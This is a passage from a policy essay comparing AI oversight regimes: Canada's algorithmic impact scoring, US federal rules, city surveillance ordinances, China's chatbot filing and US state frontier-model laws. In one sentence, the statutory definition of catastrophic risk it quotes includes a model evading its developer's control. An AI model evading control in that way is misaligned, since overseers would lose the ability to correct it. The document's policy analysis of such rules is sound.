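A department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into service, to check that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the second version. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026.

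The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about the decision to deploy: why the department wants to automate, whether it considered doing the work without automation, and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. Mashaw's theory requires reasons of this kind. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment does not cover alternatives. A department can give perfunctory answers, but the public can read them.

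Other questions cover how long the effects of a decision could last, whether they are reversible, and how badly it would affect people if the system wrongly included or overlooked them. The department must also disclose whether the algorithm is a trade secret or hard to explain, and whether the department has tested the system on people of different genders, ages, races and disabilities. The mitigation questions are about consultation, data quality, privacy, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision.

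A department that does not know the answer to a question must "select the lowest score option". This is sensible for mitigation questions, where it gives the department no credit, but it undermines the exercise for risk questions, because a department that has not looked for a danger can score lower than one that has looked and found it. Unknown risks should receive the highest score until the department investigates them. Some questions about training data do let the department answer "unsure" and make it explain why, which at least shows readers what the department does not know.

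### From answers to a level

Suppose a department wants to use a machine learning model to decide which requests for emergency benefits are probably fraudulent. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are real.

| Risk area | Maximum | Score | What the department reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | It serves disadvantaged groups, and fraudsters may try to exploit the system |
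| System | 17 | 8 | An outside company developed the model |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | The model's results are hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | The decision concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 30 | A wrongful refusal could affect someone for months |
| Data | 55 | 32 | The model combines personal information from several sources |
| Total | 169 | 95 | |

The raw score *R* is 95, or 56.2% of the maximum. The department then adds up its mitigation score *M*, which can be at most 77. If *M* is at least 80% of that maximum, the secretariat's rules deduct 15% from the raw score. The final score *S* is therefore

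*S* = *R* if *M* < 61.6, and *S* = 0.85 × *R* if *M* ≥ 61.6.

Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% and above. If the department has 61 mitigation points, its score stays at 56.2%, which puts the model at Level III. With 62 points, the score falls to 80.75, or 47.8%, which puts the model at Level II.

The table below shows what each level requires, based on the draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The government circulated this draft for comment before the 2025 amendment, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

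| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | In plain language, wherever people apply | Same as Level I | Must also direct people to a published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | A published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation of any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
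| Human involvement | The system may decide alone, but staff can override it | Same as Level I | A person must make the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of the programme, and the deputy head runs the whole department. The draft changed approvals mainly at the lower levels. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no approval at Levels I and II, and no public notice at Level I.

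At Level IV, elected ministers must approve the system. Australia's cabinet also approved Robodebt, but Canadian ministers should have better information because the department must first publish its assessment and at least a summary of the experts' review. The Government of Canada (2025) describes peer review as a check on the assessment's content, technical soundness and ethical considerations, so it could expose an answer in the questionnaire that suits the department. However, the department chooses the experts and may hire a contractor as one of them. It must consult them but need not follow their advice.

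### Should good safeguards lower the level?

In the example, one extra mitigation point lets the model refuse people without an official considering their cases. It also moves approval from the head of the department to the official who runs the programme and probably wants the system. The same discount can move a system with a raw score between 76% and about 88% from Level IV to Level III, so ministers no longer have to approve it.

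One argument for the discount is that it rewards departments for testing their data, keeping audit trails and making appeals easier, all of which can make errors rarer or easier to correct. If safeguards did not affect the impact level, departments would have less reason to add any that the directive did not require.

But these safeguards do not make a wrongful refusal less serious for someone who cannot pay the rent. The questionnaire also gives credit for consulting other parts of the government, which may not reduce the particular danger that raised the risk score. It would be better to let strong mitigation reduce how often reports are due or how much paperwork is required, but base human involvement and approval on the raw score. If the government keeps the deduction for mitigation, an outside reviewer should at least confirm the mitigation answers before a system moves down a level.

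Adding up points also means that a system with very serious effects could fall below Level III. The data questions are worth 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. A system with full marks for impact and for the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need 27 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Most such systems would get some of those points, but not necessarily enough. A simple correction would put any system with potentially irreversible or very serious effects at Level III or above, whatever its total.

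Even the highest score does not rule a system out. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime. Such a list is useful because some systems should not be used, however carefully a department fills in the form.

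The requirement for a human decision at Level III is also weaker than it looks, because the draft tells staff to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness but sets no minimum time and requires no test of how many errors they catch. Departments must record complaints and staff overrides of the system, and use those records to correct problems. If they also published how often staff overrode each system, outsiders could begin to judge whether staff were really reviewing its recommendations.

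### How many departments comply?

In April 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, listed about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, but departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The gap was large enough to raise doubts about compliance, though it does not prove that most departments broke the rules, because many tools were outside the directive or older than it.

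The government published its own register of AI systems in November 2025, and described it as a way to inform Canadians about where and how departments use AI (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% were for internal use. That figure cannot show how many needed an assessment, since a tool that only immigration officers use may still score applicants.

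Officials assembled the register from published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions, access to information requests and other existing records. Their need to search old requests from journalists and citizens suggests that some departments did not know, or had not reported, which systems they were running. Assessments are supposed to be published on the government's open data portal, but only some are, according to Scassa in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. Scassa recommends linking each register entry to its assessment, which would let anyone see which assessments are missing. The government consulted the public on an improved version of the register between January and March 2026 and planned to publish the responses in the autumn, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

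Das and colleagues criticise the register for describing AI as a reliable tool and leaving out the staff discretion, training and uncertainty involved in using it. They conclude that the register risks providing "visibility without contestability". They studied what departments disclosed rather than how they work, so a department with a sparse entry may still train its staff well. Their criticism of the register is still fair, because someone who has lost a benefit cannot contest a system knowing only its name and purpose.

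The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning model that helps manage employment insurance work runs to 20 pages. The model scored 30 raw points under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which placed it at Level I, so the department did not need a peer review or have to notify claimants. A reader who thought the score was too low could examine the answers behind it, but nobody outside the department had to examine them before the model went into use.

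Departments have also had trouble knowing what counts as good enough. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, a person who worked on the directive told MPs that departments had looked for a standard to meet, but nobody had developed one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records that, during the directive's third review in 2022, outside groups asked for stronger oversight and for assessments that were better and easier to find.

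### What happens to a department that ignores the directive

The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure it considers appropriate and the Financial Administration Act permits. It sets no fixed penalty and does not require a department to switch off a system that lacks an assessment. The fourth review proposed deleting the passage on consequences because a broader government policy already covers them, so the board would keep its powers.

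A more useful proposal in that review would require the responsible assistant deputy minister to sign a summary of how the system complies and send it to the secretariat before the system goes into service. The secretariat would publish an annual overview. The current guidance on the questionnaire cites a reporting rule with the same number, which suggests that the government adopted some version of the proposal. A signature makes it harder for officials to avoid responsibility when many people are involved, although the secretariat still has to read the summaries and act on them.

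People affected by a system can do little to enforce the directive themselves. Mabkhout, in an article on the directive's legal status, argues that instruments of this kind guide officials' discretion but are not truly binding in law. Someone refused a benefit can ask a court to review the refusal under ordinary administrative law, and the department's failure to follow its own rules may help the case. But no statute gives that person a right to an assessment, and ministers can weaken the directive without a vote in Parliament.

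### The American rule for federal agencies

The US government chose a yes-or-no test instead of a score. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It defined AI as "high-impact", with or without human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum also listed uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact.

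This definition avoids averaging a grave effect with harmless answers about data. But it is narrower than Canada's, which covers any system that contributes to a decision. An American agency could argue that a fraud score was only one of several factors a caseworker considered, and therefore not a principal basis for refusing a benefit.

For high-impact uses, the agency had to test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. The assessment covered the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who had not worked on the system had to review it, and an official had to sign to accept the remaining risk. The agency also had to train operators, arrange human oversight, monitor the system and give people a way to appeal.

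OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place and told them to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply, a clearer consequence than any in the Canadian directive. However, an agency's own chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could also exempt small, short pilots, whereas Canada applies its rules to any pilot that affects real people.

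American agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but the memorandum did not require them to publish their impact assessments. They therefore have to justify a system mostly to themselves and to OMB, whereas a Canadian department has to give its reasons to the public if it publishes its assessment.

### A government that grades itself

A clear advantage of self-scoring is that the people who know most about a system have to write down its risks before they use it. Publishing the assessment then lets a parliamentary committee or a journalist test it.

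This process is weak because the department that scores a system benefits from a low score. The department answers the questions and claims the reduction in the score, and at the lower levels its own official who runs the programme approves the system. The secretariat oversees compliance, but it belongs to the same government and also promotes the use of AI. Canada's auditor general, who reports to Parliament, would be a better choice to recalculate a random sample of scores each year. Even 20 audits a year would give departments a reason to answer carefully, and would cost far less than having a regulator approve every system.

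None of this applies to a private bank that uses similar software to refuse a loan. A federal bill to regulate high-impact AI in the private sector, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Quebec requires companies to tell people when software alone makes a decision about them, but that rule, like Article 22, concerns individual decisions. Federal departments that license software must keep the right to test it and to have outsiders audit it, so a company that wants a federal contract may have to open its system to inspection, though it can sell the same system to a bank without doing so.

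## Permission before use: American city councils and China's internet regulator

Canadian departments mostly approve their own systems, and ministers decide only on the highest-scoring ones. More than twenty American cities and counties require police and other departments to get elected councillors' permission before using surveillance technology. China requires companies to clear chatbots and similar services with a government regulator before offering them to the public. Both arrangements have run for several years, long enough to show whether requiring permission also makes anyone answer to the public.

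### How a city department asks

Most of the recent disputes concern licence-plate readers, which are cameras with image-recognition software that reads the plates of passing cars and records the time and place. Police can search the records to find out where a car has been. Flock Safety supplies many of the cameras.

Under the ordinances in Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco, a police department that wants such cameras must first write an impact report on what the cameras would collect and how they could affect civil liberties, and an advisory body then comments. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission is made up of residents, and Seattle's Community Surveillance Working Group writes its own assessment. San Francisco's advisory board consists of city employees, who are probably less inclined to challenge a colleague's proposal.

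*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, describes the rest of the procedure. The department must publish its impact report and proposed rules at least 30 days before the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, considers them. The board approves the rules if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the rules will safeguard civil rights and liberties. Departments then report every two years on how they use the technology; until an amendment in December 2024, they reported every year. If the city breaks the ordinance and does not correct the problem within 30 days of a written complaint, anyone affected can sue.

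The San Francisco Administrative Code also requires a department to get the board's approval before arranging to receive data regularly from someone else's surveillance technology. Without this rule, the police could avoid the approval requirement by buying access to a private company's cameras.

Oakland's council unanimously passed its surveillance technology ordinance in 2018. City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018) calls it the strongest in the country because it protects whistleblowers and forbids the city from signing non-disclosure agreements. A ban on such agreements would have helped Houston's teachers, whose employer could not show them how a supplier had calculated their scores. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) banned biometric surveillance and predictive policing technology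 outright. The American Civil Liberties Union, which promoted such ordinances across the country, defends them on democratic grounds. Ozer's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* describes residents taking back control from secret police surveillance.

### Oakland's council overrules its privacy commission

In 2025 Oakland's police asked for a two-year contract with Flock that would keep nearly 300 license plate readers running and add as many as 40 cameras. The Privacy Advisory Commission voted 4–2 against it in October, and the council's Public Safety Committee split 2–2 in November, Piedmont Exedra reports. About 200 people signed up to speak at the committee meeting, according to KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate*. Two privacy commissioners, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned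 over what they saw as the city's growing emphasis on mass surveillance, Local News Matters reports. In December the full council approved the contract 7–1.

The council attached conditions to the deal. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, an aggregator's summary, lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, double approval for any new data-sharing, quarterly independent audits and a new tender within 18 months. The commission could not stop the contract, but its objections probably made it harder for the council to approve the police's proposal unchanged.

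The police argue that the cameras work, citing a 42% fall in vehicle theft from 2024 to 2025 (Hoodline, 2025). Car theft was also falling across the United States, so comparing two years in one city cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused. An impact report could have proposed a better test, such as putting cameras in some districts first and comparing them with similar districts that had none.

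Eight months after the vote, the city had not signed the contract, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). Conditions that depended on the contract would not bind Flock until both sides signed it. The commission continued its annual reviews in the meantime, and the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Draft Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a June discussion of the police's 2025 report on the readers.

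### Seattle expands a pilot before evaluating it

In 2024, Seattle's council approved a pilot of police cameras in public places. The City of Seattle's published ordinance required the police to report on evaluations at the end of 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, before the first evaluation was due, the council voted 7–2 to extend the cameras to three more areas. By the same margin, it gave police access to 145 traffic cameras. More than 100 people had spoken over three hours, and the vast majority opposed both measures, according to KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance despite public concerns about potential abuse*.

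The council considered five amendments and passed one. According to West Seattle Blog's *City Council votes to expand surveillance-camera network for SPD’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2025), it allows a 60-day pause if there is evidence that anyone could use the data for civil immigration enforcement. The Burner, a local site hostile to the cameras, reports that the council rejected amendments to require a review of whether the cameras reduced crime and to end the pilot in 2028 unless the city renewed it. Those two amendments would have been more useful than the pause. The police had promised to end the programme if the data showed it was ineffective, but an end date would have made them prove that it worked to keep it.

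Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the Public Safety Committee, argued in Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025) that the legislation balanced safety and privacy appropriately. The city's police commission and its civil rights office had written to the police chief with concerns. The chief replied before the vote in a letter that the Seattle Police Department published, so councillors could read both sides.

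Mayor Katie Wilson, who had campaigned against surveillance, then paused most of the expansion and asked the Policing Project at New York University to audit the programme's risks to civil liberties. She restarted the expansion on 10 November 2026. Sundberg (2026), in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*, notes that the auditors did not examine cybersecurity, although data security was one of Wilson's reasons for the pause. Attanasio (2026), in *Seattle Mayor Expands Police Camera Surveillance Today*, reports that the cameras can go up at once but new safeguards will take four to six months. This is the wrong order for a requirement meant to apply before deployment, because residents near the new cameras bear the risk while the city writes the rules. KIRO 7's *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026) reports that in mid-November councillors were considering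 legislation to restrict the rollout.

Seattle has since strengthened one requirement for officials to explain their decisions. If federal authorities demand licence-plate reader data for immigration enforcement, the mayor must write to the council explaining how she and the police chief have decided to respond, according to the Everett Post.

### How often councils refuse

Seattle's council approved every group of impact reports listed in the city's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*. San Francisco's board had approved 53 sets of rules by August 2024. Outright refusal seems to have been rare, but these figures don't show which proposals departments withdrew, rewrote or never made because they expected to lose. A council that approves nearly every proposal may still have led departments to make better ones.

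Refusals became more common in 2026, largely because residents feared that immigration authorities would get the data. In September the council in Albany, California, rejected a contract with Motorola for licence-plate readers, even though it would have reduced the number of readers (Aleksey, *Flock is out*, 2026). San Diego's council voted 7–0 on 16 November to stop using Flock, five months after a majority had voted to continue (KPBS report in PANA, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026). San Francisco's Flock contract comes up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*, 2026).

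A decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, mainly to collect data on things like traffic, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune in PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). Police later began using the footage in investigations, which councillors had not discussed when they approved the streetlights. The public outcry led the city to adopt its surveillance ordinance. Because a vote protects people only against the uses that a department discloses, the ordinances require approval of the rules for using a device as well as its purchase.

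### Technology that never reaches a vote

San Francisco's ordinance allows departments to keep using technology they already had in 2019 until the board votes on rules for it. Departments were supposed to submit those rules by the end of that year. The San Francisco Controller's Office found that 31 older technologies still had no approved rules, and 22 of them belonged to the police, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The city, which had one full-time employee to administer the ordinance, blamed the pandemic and a lack of staff. But departments also benefit from delay, since the board cannot reject rules it has never received. Requiring departments to stop using unapproved technology after a fixed date would remove that advantage.

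Secure Justice, a non-profit that Hofer runs, tried to enforce the deadline by sending the city a formal complaint in June 2023 and taking legal action in July 2024. Nobody in Canada has a comparable right to sue over a missing assessment.

Other technologies are exempt because of who owns them. California cities may not obstruct the investigations of a sheriff or district attorney, so in San Francisco either office can exempt a technology by certifying in a letter that the ordinance would obstruct its investigations. Together they have exempted 48 technologies, including facial recognition software, but a device that anonymously counts park visitors goes through the full procedure. The auditors recommended matching scrutiny to risk, as in San Jose, where only high-risk uses go to the council. San Francisco's board disagreed, arguing that treating all surveillance technology as risky is fairer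 and more consistent. The auditors have the better case, because a city with so few privacy staff should not spend their time on low-risk devices such as park counters.

In March 2024 San Francisco's voters widened the exemptions by passing Proposition E. The police may now try a new technology for up to a year before submitting rules, and then keep using it until the board decides. This writes into law the "test and learn" approach that Britain's DWP used without such permission. The police chief alone now decides on new public safety cameras, after holding a community meeting and reading a summary of the comments (San Francisco Police Department, 2024). Supporters wanted to free the police from paperwork. The voters' choice was as democratic as any council vote, but residents who object to new cameras must now take their objections to the official who wants them.

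AI tools can also escape because these ordinances define surveillance, not AI. San Francisco's covers technology designed or primarily intended to collect, process or share information that someone could link to a person or group. Software that predicts burglaries street by street might fall outside that definition, which may be why Oakland banned predictive policing by name. A model that scores benefit claims from a city's existing records would probably not need a council vote either, although it could do a person more harm than a camera. In late 2024 San Francisco passed a separate ordinance that requires a public inventory of the city's AI, but a tool's inclusion doesn't mean the city needs permission to use it.

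Updates to approved technology can also avoid the full procedure. The City of Seattle reported that from January to September 2025 it identified no new surveillance technology that needed an impact report, but made "material updates" to three existing impact reports, on tracking devices, cameras and the software of the police's real-time crime centre. The working group received notice of these updates but did not have to assess them. If a supplier adds AI analysis to an approved product, the new feature may therefore get less independent scrutiny than the original product.

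Police can also get around a local ban by turning to other agencies. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches at least five times after the city banned its own departments from doing so.

Approved technology is hard to judge when follow-up reports contain little information. San Francisco's fire department reported only that its drones had "been used according to policy", and the city's police reported only how many alerts their gunshot detectors had triggered. San Jose's 2023 report on its gunshot detectors was more useful to councillors because it showed how many alerts were accurate. Of 270 alerts, 172 were real gunshots, 51 were false alarms, and most of the rest were unexplained.

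### China: services that could sway or mobilise the public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer the technology to the public. A provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from China's 2018 rules for online platforms, which cover forums, blogs, chat groups, live streams and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people to take a particular action.

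This impact threshold depends on what a service could do, whatever its provider intends. Officials have interpreted it broadly enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public. But it has little to do with whether a system makes consequential decisions about individuals. A company that ranks its own job applicants with an in-house model would not need to file, because it does not offer a service to the public, while a company with a public chatbot that writes poems probably would. The threshold shows that the government's main concern is what large numbers of people read, say and do together.

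Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a provider usually has to file its algorithms with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. For the service filing, the company assesses its model or hires someone to do so, then submits the assessment with its rules for labelling training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials test the model themselves before passing the file to the national office, which publishes the names of services that succeed. A company that only connects its app to a model already on the list can register with the local office instead.

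The tests come from a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, and which became the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025. The 2024 document sets these pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
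| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. It must include questions about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. Several would concern regulators anywhere, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information. The first group consists of violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to subvert state power and damaging the country's image.

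The pass marks give a Chinese provider a more definite target than the EU's AI Act gives a European one. However, a pass mark of 90% is only as precise as the definition of an acceptable answer, and officials decide what is acceptable for political questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing models with large batches of questions, many politically sensitive, and that one company failed at first without getting a clear reason.

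### Over a thousand services on the list

The regulator had recorded 64 services by the end of 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, when another 955 applications had registered to use a model already on file (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The list includes well-known models such as DeepSeek (CGTN, *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority*, 2025). Every service must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number, so users can check whether it is on the list.

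If a provider skips the procedure, the authorities can warn it, order it to correct the problem or suspend its service. Enforcement appears to be extensive. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the July newsletter of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The campaign covered several kinds of violation, so it is unclear how many of these products had failed to file. At the end of June, the official lists contained 988 services and 598 applications, about a ninth of the campaign's total, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*

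Chinese officials present the regime as a service to industry as well as a safeguard. Beijing's internet office gives companies individual guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By February 2026, 216 models had completed filing in Beijing. The growing number of filed models suggests that an AI industry can develop under prior approval. The regime also applies to private companies before their models reach the public, a power no American city council has.

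Critics object to the regime's purpose. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that censorship now extends to the design and operation of AI systems. Unlike a newspaper censor, who removes particular articles, a model trained to avoid a subject avoids it in every conversation, and the user may never know that an answer was possible. The procedure that filters out racist answers therefore also protects the government from criticism.

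### Is prior approval enough?

| | American city councils | China's regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | City departments, often the police | Companies offering generative AI to the public |
| Who decides | Elected councillors, with advice from a separate body | Provincial and national officials |
| By what criteria | In San Francisco, benefits against costs, and protection of civil rights | Security tests that include political content |
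| What the public can read | Impact reports, rules, votes and later reports | The names and numbers of successful services |
| Who can object beforehand | Anyone, at a public hearing | The procedure has no public hearing |
| Who can go to court | In San Francisco, anyone affected by an uncorrected breach | Perhaps the company, though its rights are uncertain |

The company's rights are uncertain partly because China calls the procedure a filing rather than a licence. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, officials who refuse a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. A regulator that treats its approval as a filing can avoid those duties, even if a company cannot realistically launch without that approval. Users and competitors are in an even weaker position because the CAC does not publish the assessments or announce which services it turned down.

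By Bovens's definition, a Chinese provider is accountable to the regulator, because it has to explain its model and the regulator can judge the explanation and keep the service off the market. But the public cannot see the explanation or question the regulator about its judgement. If the CAC approves a dangerous chatbot or blocks a harmless one for political reasons, nobody outside the state can make it justify that choice. Prior approval can therefore give a government tight control over deployment without making either the company or the government accountable to the public.

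Unelected officials can still be publicly accountable if they publish their reasons, a parliament can question them and courts can overturn their decisions. Medicines regulators are unelected, and so would be the AI regulator that Britain's human rights committee wants. American bills that would require developers of the most capable models to get approval before release would need the same safeguards.

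The American councils come much closer to public accountability than China's regulator does, mainly because of what happens before and after the vote. Residents in Oakland and Seattle could read the proposals and knew which councillors had ignored them. San Diego's council changed its mind within five months, which would have been much harder if approval were permanent and the police did not have to discuss the cameras in public again. San Francisco's empty reports show how easily accountability can fail after a vote. Council approval would mean more if it expired after two or three years unless the department produced evidence that the technology worked.

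Neither regime specifies who reviews a system's mistakes about a particular person. In 2009 San Francisco police stopped Denise Green at gunpoint and handcuffed her because a licence-plate reader had misread one digit and no officer had properly checked the plate. Green sued, and the city settled in 2015 for $495,000. A council vote on the readers would not by itself have prevented the stop, but councillors can require, as a condition of approval, that an officer compare the plate with the alert before stopping anyone.

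## The release of the most capable models: American state laws and federal proposals

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. Unlike China's filing regime, these laws don't require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a release, and the two newest appeared in the week ending 4 December 2026. The state laws cover a developer's decision to release or use a model, but don't give people a right to a review of decisions later made about them using the model.

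### Three laws with nearly the same text

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

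| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and audit start in 2028 |
| Published by the day of release | Report on the model, with risk summaries from large developers | Same | Same, with summaries that software can read |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
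| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the act. The framework describes how the company looks for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, and takes the results into account when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively itself. The company chooses its own thresholds, but the Attorney General can seek a fine if it ignores them after publishing them, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable.

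This gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to "consider" evidence that a model could help build a biological weapon is much harder to break than a promise to withhold any such model. SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General reject a framework for being too weak.

Developers must publish a report on each new model before or at release. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that publishes the report at release gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. By comparison, San Francisco's police must normally publish a proposal 30 days before the city's board considers it.

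The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, so the risk of one fine will rarely outweigh the cost of delaying a major release. The developer may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that officials will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce the act. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on general employment law.

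### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

The three acts define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
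- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as loss of property. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

The "single incident" condition could exclude very large losses. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 10,000. If a government department repeated the Robodebt scheme with a frontier model, the result would probably not count as a catastrophe under these acts, however large the sum, because the model would be doing what officials had asked.

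A reasonable case for such a high threshold is that it confines the laws to a handful of companies and to disasters that no court could put right afterwards. Legislators who want to cover a flawed benefits system or hiring tool need a different kind of law, and most of the rules on consequential decisions are already of that kind.

### How New York lost its ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed a much stricter RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons or a model's own criminal conduct.

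The governor signed that text on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives both dates. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a literal count was 19 March, so the ban may have been in force for eight days.

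The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and replaces it with one close to California's law.

| | Signed in December 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of an unreasonably dangerous model | Forbidden | No such rule |
| What the Attorney General can seek | Fines, and a court order to stop a breach | Fines |
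| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computation cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Officials' access to the safety plan | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No specific right to an unredacted copy |
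| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such rule |

Under the original ban, the developer would have judged the risk itself instead of applying for a license, and the Attorney General could then have gone to court if she disagreed. A judge might have had to decide within days whether a model's risk was "unreasonable", a term the act did not define. But the Attorney General would have had the safety plan and detailed test records to support her case. Losing that access may matter as much as losing the ban, since officials could hardly have enforced the ban without evidence.

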